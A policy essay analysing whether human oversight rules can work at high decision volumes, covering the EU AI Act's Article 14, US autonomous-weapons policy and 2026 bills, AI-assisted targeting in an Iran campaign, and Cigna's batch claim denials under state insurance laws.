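The *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, which the Commission used for its 2021 proposal, estimated the cost of human oversight at €7,764 for a typical AI system. Of this, €6,400 a year pays for a tenth of a full-time data scientist. Another €500 is for software, and €864 covers 27 hours of work on hiring, software upgrades and training. At the study's rate of €32 an hour, €6,400 buys 200 hours of oversight a year, or about 48 minutes per working day.

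For a lender that assesses 1,000 loan applications a year, 200 hours is 12 minutes per application, which might allow a reasonable review. With 10,000 applications, it is 72 seconds each, and with a million, 0.7 seconds. The Commission's impact assessment used a similar figure of €5,000 to €8,000 a year for oversight "where this is appropriate", which would pay for roughly 156 to 250 hours at the same rate.

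The Commission probably did not expect anyone to look at each decision. The study budgets for a data scientist, who is well suited to monitoring a system's behaviour but not the obvious person to decide whether a family qualifies for a loan. Its list of likely activities includes detecting anomalies and providing a stop button, but not reviewing individual cases.

The calculation does not account for the number of decisions a system makes. The study team estimated the cost of oversight for a hypothetical system worth €170,000 and assumed that costs would rise in proportion to a system's value. On that basis, a €340,000 system gets 400 hours of oversight and a €50,000 system gets about 59, even if the cheaper one makes a hundred times as many decisions. The team used this method to estimate costs for the whole economy, not to plan staffing, and acknowledged that it did not know what kind of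 oversight would count as meaningful in each case. Still, the official forecast for the Act contained no estimate of how many decisions a person would have to oversee. The impact assessment's total for compliance costs, €100 million to €500 million, excluded oversight because that cost falls on the users of AI and not on its suppliers.

According to the study, some respondents to the Commission's consultation warned that human oversight could do harm when a very fast response is needed, such as in avoiding an accident or in high-frequency trading. Laux and Ruschemeier quote a European Parliament opinion that says keeping a human in the loop as a corrective "is not feasible in all cases" and calls for safety by design alongside trained human overseers. The Act's final preamble does not repeat this explicit warning, and Article 14 has no exemption for systems that act too fast for a person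 to correct.

### The case that Article 14 is flexible enough

Defenders of Article 14 have a strong reply, which is that the article requires review of each output only for biometric matches and so does not assume that the number of outputs is manageable. It requires oversight measures commensurate with the circumstances. If a system is too fast or produces too many outputs for case-by-case review, the provider can choose another form of oversight, and a low cost estimate would then be consistent with the rule.

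Wojdyło's article in In Principle gives a broad reading of this flexibility. He thinks overseers may review reversible outputs after the event, and only in selected cases, such as those that the people affected have challenged. He regards periodic checks of a sample as good practice, and thinks overseers could check a low-risk system only at intervals. He also thinks high-level supervision could satisfy the stop-button requirement, if people know how the system generally behaves and can correct or halt it for the future. Overseers may use other software, as long as a person remains genuinely aware of what the system is doing. On this reading, a lender making a million reversible decisions a year could comply with a small team.

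Even on his account, the flexibility has limits. Article 14(4)(d) refers to overriding or not using the system "in any particular situation", and Wojdyło concludes that, where outputs are irreversible, someone must be able to assess each one before it takes effect. In his example, software monitors several thousand students during an exam and can remove those it suspects of cheating. Removed students lose the chance to sit the exam, so a person should examine each case first. He considers this realistic, but whether it is depends on the number of alerts. With 5,000 students and a two-hour exam, flagging 1% of them produces an alert about every two and a half minutes. Flagging 10% produces one every 14 seconds, which is too fast for a single overseer to examine each case properly. His reading therefore still assumes that the volume of irreversible decisions is manageable. Wojdyło accepts that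 prior assessment may be very difficult for systems that manage critical infrastructure, and that some fast systems may have to become less efficient.

The wording also gives less support to relaxed oversight than its defenders suggest. Paragraph 3 ties oversight measures to risk, autonomy and context. Greater risk and autonomy would normally call for stronger measures, and very fast systems often have considerable autonomy. Nothing in the text expressly permits less oversight because people cannot keep up, although speed could count as part of the context and "appropriate and proportionate" leaves further flexibility. Wojdyło himself warns against using appropriateness to excuse omitting any listed measure, and would prefer that providers change the system's architecture.

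The main weakness of this flexibility is that Article 14 sets no threshold beyond which oversight counts as impossible. Suppose a lender's staff read every file at 1,000 applications a year, read a sample at 100,000, and watch a dashboard at ten million. Each applicant gets less protection as the volume grows, but the lender can still describe each arrangement as commensurate with its new context. The article never requires the lender to stop growing, slow the system down or tell a regulator that meaningful oversight has ended.

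The word "effectively" sets a minimum. A market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, can order a system off the market if it presents a risk and fails to meet the requirements. It could decide that a dashboard was not effective oversight of ten million loans. But the lender could not have worked out that limit from the article, and would learn it only after an investigation. The GDPR offers some further protection. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that complying with Articles 14 and 26 of the Act does not prevent a decision from being solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR, so a lender with dashboard oversight would still need one of the GDPR's exceptions. Article 22 does not cover systems that make no significant decisions about individuals, such as software that runs a power grid.

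The defenders are therefore right that Article 14 does not assume a person can review every output. It makes the broader assumption that every high-risk system has some arrangement under which people can oversee it effectively. If a system has no such arrangement, it follows that nobody may lawfully sell it. The Act provides no test for identifying such systems, and companies have little reason to look for one.

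A fixed caseload limit in the Act would have worked poorly, because no single limit suits loan applications, exam alerts and power grids. More detailed guidance for each kind of system could work better, and the Act relies on guidelines and technical standards for much of its detail.

### Guidelines on what counts as high-risk

The Commission's first guidelines on high-risk systems address whether Article 14 applies at all. Under Article 6(3), a system in a listed field such as credit or education is not considered high-risk if it poses no significant risk and meets one of several conditions. One condition is that the system is not meant to replace or influence a person's completed assessment "without proper human review". Providers judge for themselves whether their systems qualify. According to the law firm Cooley, providers that claim the exemption must still register the system in an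 EU database because lawmakers rejected a Commission proposal to drop that duty.

A claim of human review can thus exempt a system from the Act's oversight rules, much as a human reviewer can exempt a decision from Article 22 of the GDPR. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may defer even to a system meant only to support them, and that the exemption sets no standards for the human decision-maker's role.

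The European Commission published its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* on 19 May 2026, more than three months late. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* reports that, under the draft, adding a person does not take a system out of the high-risk category if that person cannot in fact overturn the output. This would prevent providers from using the crudest form of token review to avoid the category. It is less clear how the draft would treat a clerk who is authorised to overturn the output but has only three seconds to do so. A regulator could argue that such a clerk cannot in fact overturn anything, and a provider could answer that the clerk has both the authority and the technical means to do so.

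The draft covers only classification. Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) report in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* that guidance on how to comply with the high-risk duties was still to follow. That guidance would be the natural place for the Commission to explain what "commensurate" means for a system that makes a million decisions.

### Standards that are not ready

Harmonised standards are technical specifications that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. A company that follows them can presume it meets the corresponding legal requirements. The Commission requested AI standards in May 2023. A standard on oversight could specify caseloads or response times for particular uses, or ways of measuring them.

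Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the standards refer to current research on how people work with AI, so that the requirements change as the evidence does. They suggest that the best method could be to test each oversight arrangement for automation bias with real people, but they doubt that standards bodies will prescribe anything so expensive for every high-risk system. A checklist based on the research would be cheaper, though Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, caution that checklists may be ineffective.

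The standards were not ready by the original deadline of August 2026, which Cooley gives as the main reason for postponing the high-risk rules. In late November, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho had asked the Commission to be more open about how the standards are developed. Openness matters because a caseload limit would affect both the price of AI products and the people subject to their decisions, and the companies that sell these products have a strong interest in the outcome.

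### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

Regulation 2026/1744 amended the Act in July 2026. It delayed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those for hiring and credit, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in regulated products, such as toys and medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Machinery will get equivalent requirements through separate legislation. The Commission had wanted the rules to start only once it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that the Council and Parliament rejected this in favour of fixed dates. Article 14 will therefore apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027 even if no standard on oversight exists by then, in which case companies would have to work out for themselves what effective oversight of a high-volume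 system requires.

Many systems may remain exempt from Article 14 for longer. If a provider lawfully places at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. According to Cuatrecasas, a significant design change ends this protection. Using a system to make more decisions is not obviously a change in its design. A lender could therefore adopt a system in 2027 to assess a few thousand applications a year and use it for millions by 2030 without the system ever having to meet Article 14.

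## US weapons rules and appropriate human judgment

Like Article 14 of the AI Act, Directive 3000.09 mainly regulates design. Since 2012, it has required that weapons leave room for "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also limits how long and over what area a weapon with autonomous functions may attack, and the EU rules contain no similar limits. The directive does not limit how many targets a weapon may strike, or how many a person may approve in an hour.

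### Three classes of weapon

The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or particular groups of targets, that an operator has selected, as when a pilot fires a homing missile at a chosen aircraft. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets by itself. Some autonomous weapons are operator-supervised, which means a person can watch them and stop an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

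| Class | Who selects the target | Operator's position | Senior review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | In the loop for target selection | Not required |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | On the loop | Required, except for certain defensive uses |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Neither, once the weapon is active | Required, except for some non-lethal uses such as electronic jamming |

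The directive sets out a procedure for approving autonomous weapons, which attack without anyone approving the target. It therefore does not require a person in the loop whenever the US military uses lethal force, although many people believe it does.

A commander can exercise judgment well before a weapon fires. An officer who switches on a ship's defensive guns for the night decides where they will operate, for how long and against what kind of threat, without seeing any of the targets. It is hard to prove or disprove that this anticipatory oversight amounts to an "appropriate" level of judgment because, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the phrase has lacked a clear definition.

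### Limits on time and area

The 2012 version limited only the time an attack may take, and the 2023 version added geographic area. Both limits depend on the intentions of the commander and operator, so they are only as strict as the commander's plans. An attack could last an hour over one valley or a week over a whole province and still comply, if that is what the commander intended. Neither limit restricts how many targets a weapon may attack. A swarm of drones that destroys 300 vehicles in ten minutes inside a small area can comply just as well as a single missile. A short timeframe reduces the damage a faulty weapon can do, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone can intervene, because it also gives the operator less time to notice the fault.

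### Senior review

In the 2012 version, two under secretaries of defence and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, had to approve most autonomous weapons. Before development, according to the Department of Defense, the approving officials must make sure that the design allows appropriate human judgment, respects the time limit and minimises the probability or consequences of failures. Before fielding, they must make sure that testing and training have confirmed this. The deputy secretary of defence can waive these requirements, except the legal review, if the military need is urgent.

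This form of review works well at high volume because officials examine each type of weapon, not each shot, so their workload stays the same even if the weapon later fires a thousand times a day. But the 2012 text did not require them to confirm anything about how many attacks an operator can follow at once.

### The exemption for fast attacks

The directive waives senior review for supervised weapons that target only materiel and defend bases or crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks". A time-critical attack leaves too little time for someone to approve each shot, and a saturation attack involves more incoming weapons than the crew can review.

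There is a good defence of the drafters' choice, although a critic could conclude that they saw human judgment fail at high speed and responded by removing a check. An anti-ship missile at three times the speed of sound covers about a kilometre a second, so a crew that detects it 30 kilometres away has half a minute to respond. A crew that had to examine and approve every interception could easily lose the ship. The weapon fires at objects close to whatever it protects, and most of those objects will be missiles or drones with nobody on board, so requiring approval for each shot would endanger the crew and protect hardly anyone else.

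That argument justifies letting the weapon fire without approval, but it does not justify skipping senior review, which takes place long before any battle. Officials would have months to examine whether an operator could really stop the weapon in time. They could also consider the risk to people inside a target, since an airliner or a fishing boat counts as an object and a sensor can mistake either for a threat. The exempt weapons still go through ordinary testing and legal review, and navies had used automatic defences for decades before 2012, so the drafters may have thought another layer of approval unnecessary. Even so, their decision to waive senior review looks weaker than their decision to let the weapons fire without approval.

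A bill that Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June 2026 would correct part of this. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), or HALO Act, keeps the exemption but withdraws it if the weapon's coverage area includes densely populated places or essential civilian infrastructure. Officials would then have to certify that the weapon can tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. The bill is less careful about supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, which it also exempts even though no crew's life depends on a fast response.

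The directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities. A ship's defensive gun that is exempt from senior review must still allow appropriate human judgment, but the directive does not require even that of software that spreads through an enemy's network by itself. The 2012 text does not explain the exclusion. Speed is one possible reason, since an attack on a network can be over in seconds. But the military has separate rules for cyber operations, so this exclusion is weaker evidence of what the drafters thought about speed.

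### Software that recommends targets

The directive covers weapons, and software that searches satellite images and proposes targets to an officer is not a weapon. Once the officer approves a target, an ordinary guided bomb can destroy it. Formally, a person has selected the target, so the directive requires no senior review of the strike, whether the officer spent an hour or ten seconds on the decision. In much the same way, a clerk who confirms a bank's automated refusals can keep them outside Article 22 of the GDPR, which covers decisions based solely on automated processing.

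The officer may also see only the final output of a long process. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) doubts that people have meaningful control if they approve that output without examining the data and intermediate steps behind it. It cites reports that Israeli operators often treated recommendations from a targeting system called Lavender as if they were human decisions.

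The House of Representatives' version of the 2027 defence bill would bring such software under the directive. Section 1524 would require the Pentagon to update the directive to cover AI systems meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, these include systems for developing targets and recommending attacks. The updated directive would have to address human responsibility, training, testing and intervention. Just Security's summary of the section mentions no limit on how many recommendations a person may approve.

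### More than 1,000 targets in 24 hours

The war against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 showed how much this software can speed up an air campaign. The US military used Palantir's Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main AI software platform. According to Just Security, US forces reportedly selected more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as they could have processed before Maven.

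In a sworn statement filed in a lawsuit in June, the Pentagon's chief AI officer said that work in Maven, to which the chatbot Grok contributed, helped US forces deploy over 2,000 munitions against 2,000 separate targets within 96 hours. Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets over 40 days and called the pace "near unprecedented in modern conflict".

| Reported figure | Average targets per hour | Average interval |
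|---|---|---|
| 1,000 in 24 hours (US) | 42 | 86 seconds |
| 2,000 in 96 hours (US) | 21 | 2 minutes 53 seconds |
| 17,000 in 40 days (US and Israel) | 18 | 3 minutes 23 seconds |

If a person approved every target, the first row means at least 42 approvals an hour across the whole force, or an average of one every 86 seconds. The published figures leave out how many people were approving targets, so we can't tell how long each person had to review one. Spending half an hour on each target would require 21 people at work at any moment, or 63 over three eight-hour shifts. Spending two minutes on each would require only two people at a time. A large military command could easily supply either number, so the total is compatible with both careful review and rubber-stamping. It would therefore be useful for Congress to find out how many approvers there were. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway,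 Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for lawmakers to put to defence officials about AI in targeting and the protection of civilians.

The average could mislead in either direction. Planners can examine fixed sites such as radar stations weeks before a war, which leaves less to check on the first day. But a count of targets leaves out the proposals that people reviewed and rejected, which also took time.

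The tenfold increase is more informative than the hourly rate. Unless the military also used ten times as many reviewers, or prepared many more targets in advance, each target got less human attention than before. Defenders of Maven could reply that software now does the searching and sorting, so people can spend more of their time on judgment. Just Security accepts that faster processing might help reduce civilian harm, and cautions that nobody can say definitively that AI made the pace possible. But commanders can also use the time saved on each target to strike more targets, and the reported numbers suggest this is at least part of what happened.

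How much the approval matters depends on how often the software is wrong. In early tests, Maven identified tanks correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30% in snow. Those tests are a poor guide to the 2026 system, and the military has published no comparable figure for the Iran campaign from which to estimate how many errors its reviewers needed to catch.

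### The school in Minab

In the first days of the campaign, a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab killed about 120 children, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Just Security noted in July that nobody had publicly attributed the strike to an AI error and that, according to the latest reporting, commanders had bypassed warnings about old intelligence. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

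The cause of the strike matters for oversight law because each possible cause would need a different remedy. If the intelligence was out of date and nobody had time to check it, a slower campaign or more reviewers might have prevented the strike. If commanders received a warning and went ahead, more time might have changed nothing, and a rule forbidding a strike until someone had resolved the warning would have helped more. Another possible cause is automation bias, meaning that officers trusted the software too much.

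These explanations can overlap. A commander might follow up a warning when there are ten targets but dismiss it when there are a thousand. Without the investigation's findings, this is a plausible guess, and Minab is not yet proof that the pace of approvals caused any deaths.

### Testimony in September

On 16 September 2026, witnesses told members of Congress that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled military decisions. They warned that AI shortens the time available to intervene, and that the problem extends beyond weapons that select their own targets. Oliverio (2026) reported the session for Army Times in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International, Human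 Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, a university ethics centre and a governance institute. None is a serving Pentagon official. The commission investigates human rights issues but does not write legislation.

Campaign groups had made similar arguments earlier in the year. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) contends that on-the-loop oversight fails under realistic conditions, partly because of automation bias and shortened decision times. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until rules are in place. A moratorium would remove the problem of volume, but militaries would also lose any help the software gives them in avoiding harm to civilians.

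The testimony shows that Congress has heard the objection. But it is weak evidence that approvals were too hasty, because it comes mostly from critics of military AI who had no access to the rooms where officers approved targets. People with that access have published very little, and the Pentagon's own figures measure output.

### What the bills would limit

Each year, Congress sets policy for the Pentagon and authorises most defence spending in the National Defense Authorization Act, as the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA* (2026) explains. Section 1647 of the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft for 2027, *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), would write much of Directive 3000.09 into law. The HALO Act has similar provisions with stricter wording.

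| Subject | Senate committee text, section 1647 | HALO Act |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to generate, recommend or attack targets |
| Human role | Appropriate judgment and "ultimate human responsibility" | A designated commander with ultimate discretion, judgment and control |
| Time and area | Consistent with commander's and operator's intentions | Designated timeframe, area and set of potential targets |
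| Stopping the system | At all stages "when appropriate given system design" | Clear procedures to terminate and disable all functions |
| Time to exercise judgment | No minimum | No minimum; tests "may" check that operators have enough |
| Number or pace of approvals | No limit | No limit |

Just Security reviewed the Senate proposals and also found that they do not yet address what happens when AI makes military operations faster and larger. It adds that the US military tends to resist restrictions of that kind.

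The committee's text makes it the Pentagon's policy to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI as far as practicable, with appropriate human oversight. Systems must let operators supervise them and intervene, but only "to the maximum extent practicable" and when this is appropriate given the system's design. A contractor could design a weapon that acts too fast to supervise, then argue that supervision is not appropriate for it. The qualification would then excuse the systems that are hardest to oversee.

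Section 1647 also divides "appropriate levels of human judgment", which the directive does not define, into two levels. Level 1 means that a weapon poses little or no risk to life or safety if it fails, and Level 2 means that it poses moderate to high risk. These definitions describe the danger, not how much thought a person should give to a decision. The levels fit AI capabilities other than weapons even less well. Such software reaches Level 2 if it uses legally protected personal data or if its failure would severely affect its mission. A program that recommends targets might meet neither condition and still cause civilian deaths, although the section's general aim includes reducing harm to civilians.

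Other parts of the committee's text are more useful. The military would have to keep records of target selection data and operators' actions, in enough detail for a later review. If the records included time stamps, reviewers could see how long each approval took. Weapons that were exempt from senior review under the directive could need verification, unless the bill also exempts them. Each verification would last three years, and monitoring would have to detect changes in how the military uses a system, which might include a large rise in the number of targets.

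The HALO Act comes closer to limiting the number of targets because it requires a designated set of potential targets as well as a time and place. A weapon with a list of 20 targets cannot strike a 21st without a commander's independent review. But the bill sets no maximum length for the list, so a commander could approve one with 1,000 entries. The bill also bars an uncrewed weapon that loses its communications link from selecting new targets, even if it is autonomous. This makes target selection depend on a person's ability to intervene, which the directive does only for semi-autonomous weapons.

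The bill's approach to responsibility works poorly when attacks are numerous. It requires a designated commander to be accountable for "each engagement or class of engagements" and defines that commander as the highest-ranking officer with command authority over the weapon. In a campaign with 1,000 targets a day, one senior officer could be accountable for hundreds of attacks they had never examined. Investigators would know whom to blame, which has some value, but the officer would risk becoming what Madeleine Elish calls a "moral crumple zone".

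Only the HALO Act's testing clause mentions the time that people need. As drafted, tests of a system "may" examine how operators respond, to ensure that they have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject recommendations, so the Pentagon can leave this examination out. If the word were "must", and the military then had to keep its pace within what the tests had shown to be workable, the Act would set the kind of explicit condition that oversight rules usually lack.

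A House bill would do more to slow approvals, though its sponsors present it as a guarantee of human control. According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would, for five years, require commanders to verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The check could still be worthless if the non-AI source were outdated. An old intelligence file, for example, might have confirmed that the school in Minab was a military site.

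The same bill requires "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for any intentionally lethal use of an autonomous or AI-enabled weapon. Because these are alternatives, oversight by a person on the loop would probably be enough. The bill exempts missile defence, which is consistent with the directive's treatment of fast attacks.

Two proposals in the Senate would produce evidence that could support a limit. The Warfighter AI Readiness and Preparedness Act would have the Pentagon determine the conditions under which AI improves or degrades its personnel's performance. Senator Elissa Slotkin's AI Guardrails Act would ban lethal autonomous weapons that operate without appropriate human judgment. The secretary of defence could waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances, but only for a system whose error rate is no higher than that of trained people. The committee's text keeps the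 ban but drops the waiver, which makes it stricter on paper, though its effect still depends on what "appropriate" means.

### Whether the provisions become law

The House passed its version of the defence bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). In the Senate, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) as of 1 September was a motion of 27 July to begin considering the bill. Negotiators from both chambers normally agree on a compromise, which comes to a vote in December or January. The clauses on AI remain proposals until both chambers pass the same text and the president signs it, and any of them could be dropped in the negotiations.

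A statute would be harder to change than the present policy. Small Wars Journal (2026) quotes a professor, Tsotniashvili, who warns that Pentagon directives "can be reinterpreted, waived or quietly revised" without the approval of Congress. The White House has ordered an update to Directive 3000.09, so this is a practical concern.

Enforcement would still depend on Pentagon staff. The committee wants the office that oversees weapons testing to make sure autonomous systems work in realistic conditions, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds, the Arms Control Association reports. The cut would reduce the office's capacity to test systems while the law gave it more to test.

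### The UN talks and the Red Cross proposal

Governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start drafting international rules on autonomous weapons, after 13 years of discussion. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia also resisted binding rules.

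The negotiators can draw on a proposal from the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war. Its *ICRC position on autonomous weapon systems* (2021) recommends banning autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable and those that target people. For all others, it recommends limits on the types of target, the situations in which militaries use them, and the duration, geographical area and scale of use. The limits on scale are meant to let people exercise judgment over a specific attack.

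Directive 3000.09 already deals with duration and area, so a limit on scale would be the main addition for the United States. Such a limit could, for instance, allow a weapon to strike no more than five targets before a person reviews the results. The Red Cross gives no figures, and a single number would suit few weapons, because a ship under attack may have to intercept dozens of missiles within minutes. Separate limits for each kind of weapon and mission would be more realistic, but governments would find them harder to agree on and verify.

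The Red Cross proposal also applies only to weapons that select their own targets. In the Iran campaign, as far as anyone has reported, software proposed targets and people approved them, so a treaty based on the proposal would not have limited the campaign's pace.

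## Oversight rules for insurance, platform work and online content

Health insurers, delivery apps and social networks make more decisions than their staff could examine one by one, but laws in all three fields require human involvement. Such a law could specify who reviews decisions, how long a review must take, how many cases one person may handle and what records the company must keep. Most of these laws describe the reviewer in some detail. None sets a minimum time for a review, and only the EU's directive on platform work requires a company to have enough staff.

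### Denials at 1.2 seconds each

American health insurers can refuse to pay for care they consider medically unnecessary, and many states require a doctor to review the refusal. In March 2023 the news organisation ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported on internal records from Cigna, one of the country's largest insurers. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 payment requests through a system called PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis". The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. One doctor denied 121,000 requests in two months.

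PxDx compares each test or treatment with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna accepts it. Former employees said the system sent mismatches to doctors, who signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time," one former Cigna doctor said. Ten minutes on each of the 300,000 requests would have taken 50,000 hours, or full-time work for about 150 doctors over the same two months.

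The low cost of these denials affected which bills Cigna paid. According to former executives, an ordinary denial can cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna used to pay many small bills without question. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. That is about $135 per denial, probably less than an ordinary review would have cost. If a doctor had needed to actually examine each claim, Cigna would have had little reason to stop paying for the test. A strict review requirement can therefore limit the number of denials even if the statute sets no cap.

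Patients can appeal, but Cigna expected only 5% of them to do so. Cigna refused to cover a $350 blood test for Nick van Terheyden, a doctor, and he lost an internal appeal. He won before an outside reviewer seven months after the test, which had confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. The reviewer found the test medically necessary. We can't infer from one case how often PxDx was wrong, but a doctor could have caught this error by reading the file.

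Cigna called the report "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them. *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* (Hilton, 2025) quotes a fuller statement, in which Cigna says that PxDx denies nobody care because the review happens after treatment, that most patients pay nothing extra, and that the system "is not powered by AI or an algorithm". In a court filing, the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), the company's lawyers call the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but do not offer another. They say that doctors checked the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before approving a denial.

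This reply is partly persuasive. If a policy covers a test for ten diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor can confirm the mismatch quickly and may have little to add. But 1.2 seconds seems too short even for that check. A doctor also cannot tell from billing codes alone whether a patient needed a test, and two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims lacked even basic information about the patient.

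### The case in court

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. In March 2025, the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case proceed in its *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025). The patients' health plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary. Cigna argued that it kept this promise because doctors operated its PxDx algorithm. The court rejected that reading, under which an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

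The judge also found that the patients had adequately alleged a breach of California law, which lets only a licensed physician or another competent health professional deny care as unnecessary. He reasoned that, on the alleged facts, doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm. The statute sets no minimum time for a review, and the judge did not set one either. At this stage a judge assumes that the allegations are true, as Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) explains, so the ruling does not establish that the figure is correct or that Cigna broke the law.

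Cigna won on other points. The judge dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits, and he barred three of the six patients from challenging PxDx because Cigna's evidence indicated that the system had not handled their claims. These three patients had no contrary evidence of their own and, like the Uber drivers in Amsterdam, depended on the company's records to find out how it had reached its decisions.

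A fourth patient left the case in August 2026 under a *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Only one of the two remaining patients still has a claim under California law, so the test of the state's physician rule now depends on a single named plaintiff. Cigna has produced nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and Proposed Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). In that filing, the two sides proposed a deadline of 29 October 2026 for the patients to request class-action status. The court had earlier scheduled the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

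### What the states now require

California tightened its rule while the lawsuit was pending. SB 1120 (reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 1120*, 2024) bars any "artificial intelligence, algorithm, or other software tool" from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Cigna (2025) denied in its formal answer to the lawsuit that PxDx is an algorithm, but this hardly matters under the new wording, because PxDx is plainly a software tool.

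Under SB 1120, only a licensed physician or another competent professional may decide against a patient, and they must do so by "reviewing and considering" the treating provider's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and the individual circumstances. That would be hard to do without opening the file. Software may still approve requests, which reduces the number that a person has to review.

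The law sets no minimum review time or maximum caseload. Its only time limits are deadlines of five business days for most requests, 72 hours for urgent ones and 30 days for reviews after treatment. These deadlines protect patients from delay but add to the pressure on reviewers. If requests double and the insurer hires no more reviewers, it can meet the deadlines only by spending less time on each case.

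California law does place one indirect burden on doctors who sign denials in bulk. The insurer must give the treating provider the name and direct telephone number of the professional responsible for a denial, so a doctor who signs 60,000 denials a month would get 600 calls if providers queried 1% of them.

State regulators can inspect the software, and insurers must periodically review how well it performs. The law does not require insurers to record how long each human review took, but Cigna already tracks every minute its doctors spend on coverage decisions, according to *A Doctor at Cigna Said Her Bosses Pressured Her ...* (Rucker and Armstrong, 2024). Debby Day, a former medical director, said her bosses warned her in 2020 to work faster or risk losing her job. She had been catching errors in the files, including one in which a nurse had listed a newborn's mother as the patient. Regulators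 could use time records like Cigna's to identify reviews that were too short.

Other states have followed California. RISE Health's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) counts seven that passed laws on insurers' use of AI in 2026, bringing the total to more than a dozen. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, deals most directly with batch approval. The Arizona Legislature's text requires a medical director to "individually review" each denial based on medical necessity, to exercise independent medical judgment, and not to rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

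Texas and Nebraska differ over how much the software may contribute. In Texas, an automated system may not make an adverse determination "wholly or partly", according to the American Medical Association. Nebraska only bars insurers from using AI output as the sole basis for a refusal, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Artificial Intelligence Use in Health Insurance* (2026). An insurer can get around Nebraska's wording by adding a token reviewer, and "solely" in Article 22 of the GDPR has the same weakness. The Texas wording is stricter, though an insurer might argue that flagging a mismatch is administrative support, which the law allows.

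Iowa's new law requires reviewers to be qualified, and the National Law Review reports that insurers' review organisations must attest to those qualifications in writing. The attestation would be true whether a doctor reviewed ten cases that day or 10,000.

### Enough staff to oversee platform work

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, covers platforms such as ride-hailing and food delivery apps, whose software assigns jobs, influences pay and suspends accounts. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Article 10(2) requires platforms to ensure "sufficient human resources" to oversee and evaluate how individual automated decisions affect workers. These staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for doing so.

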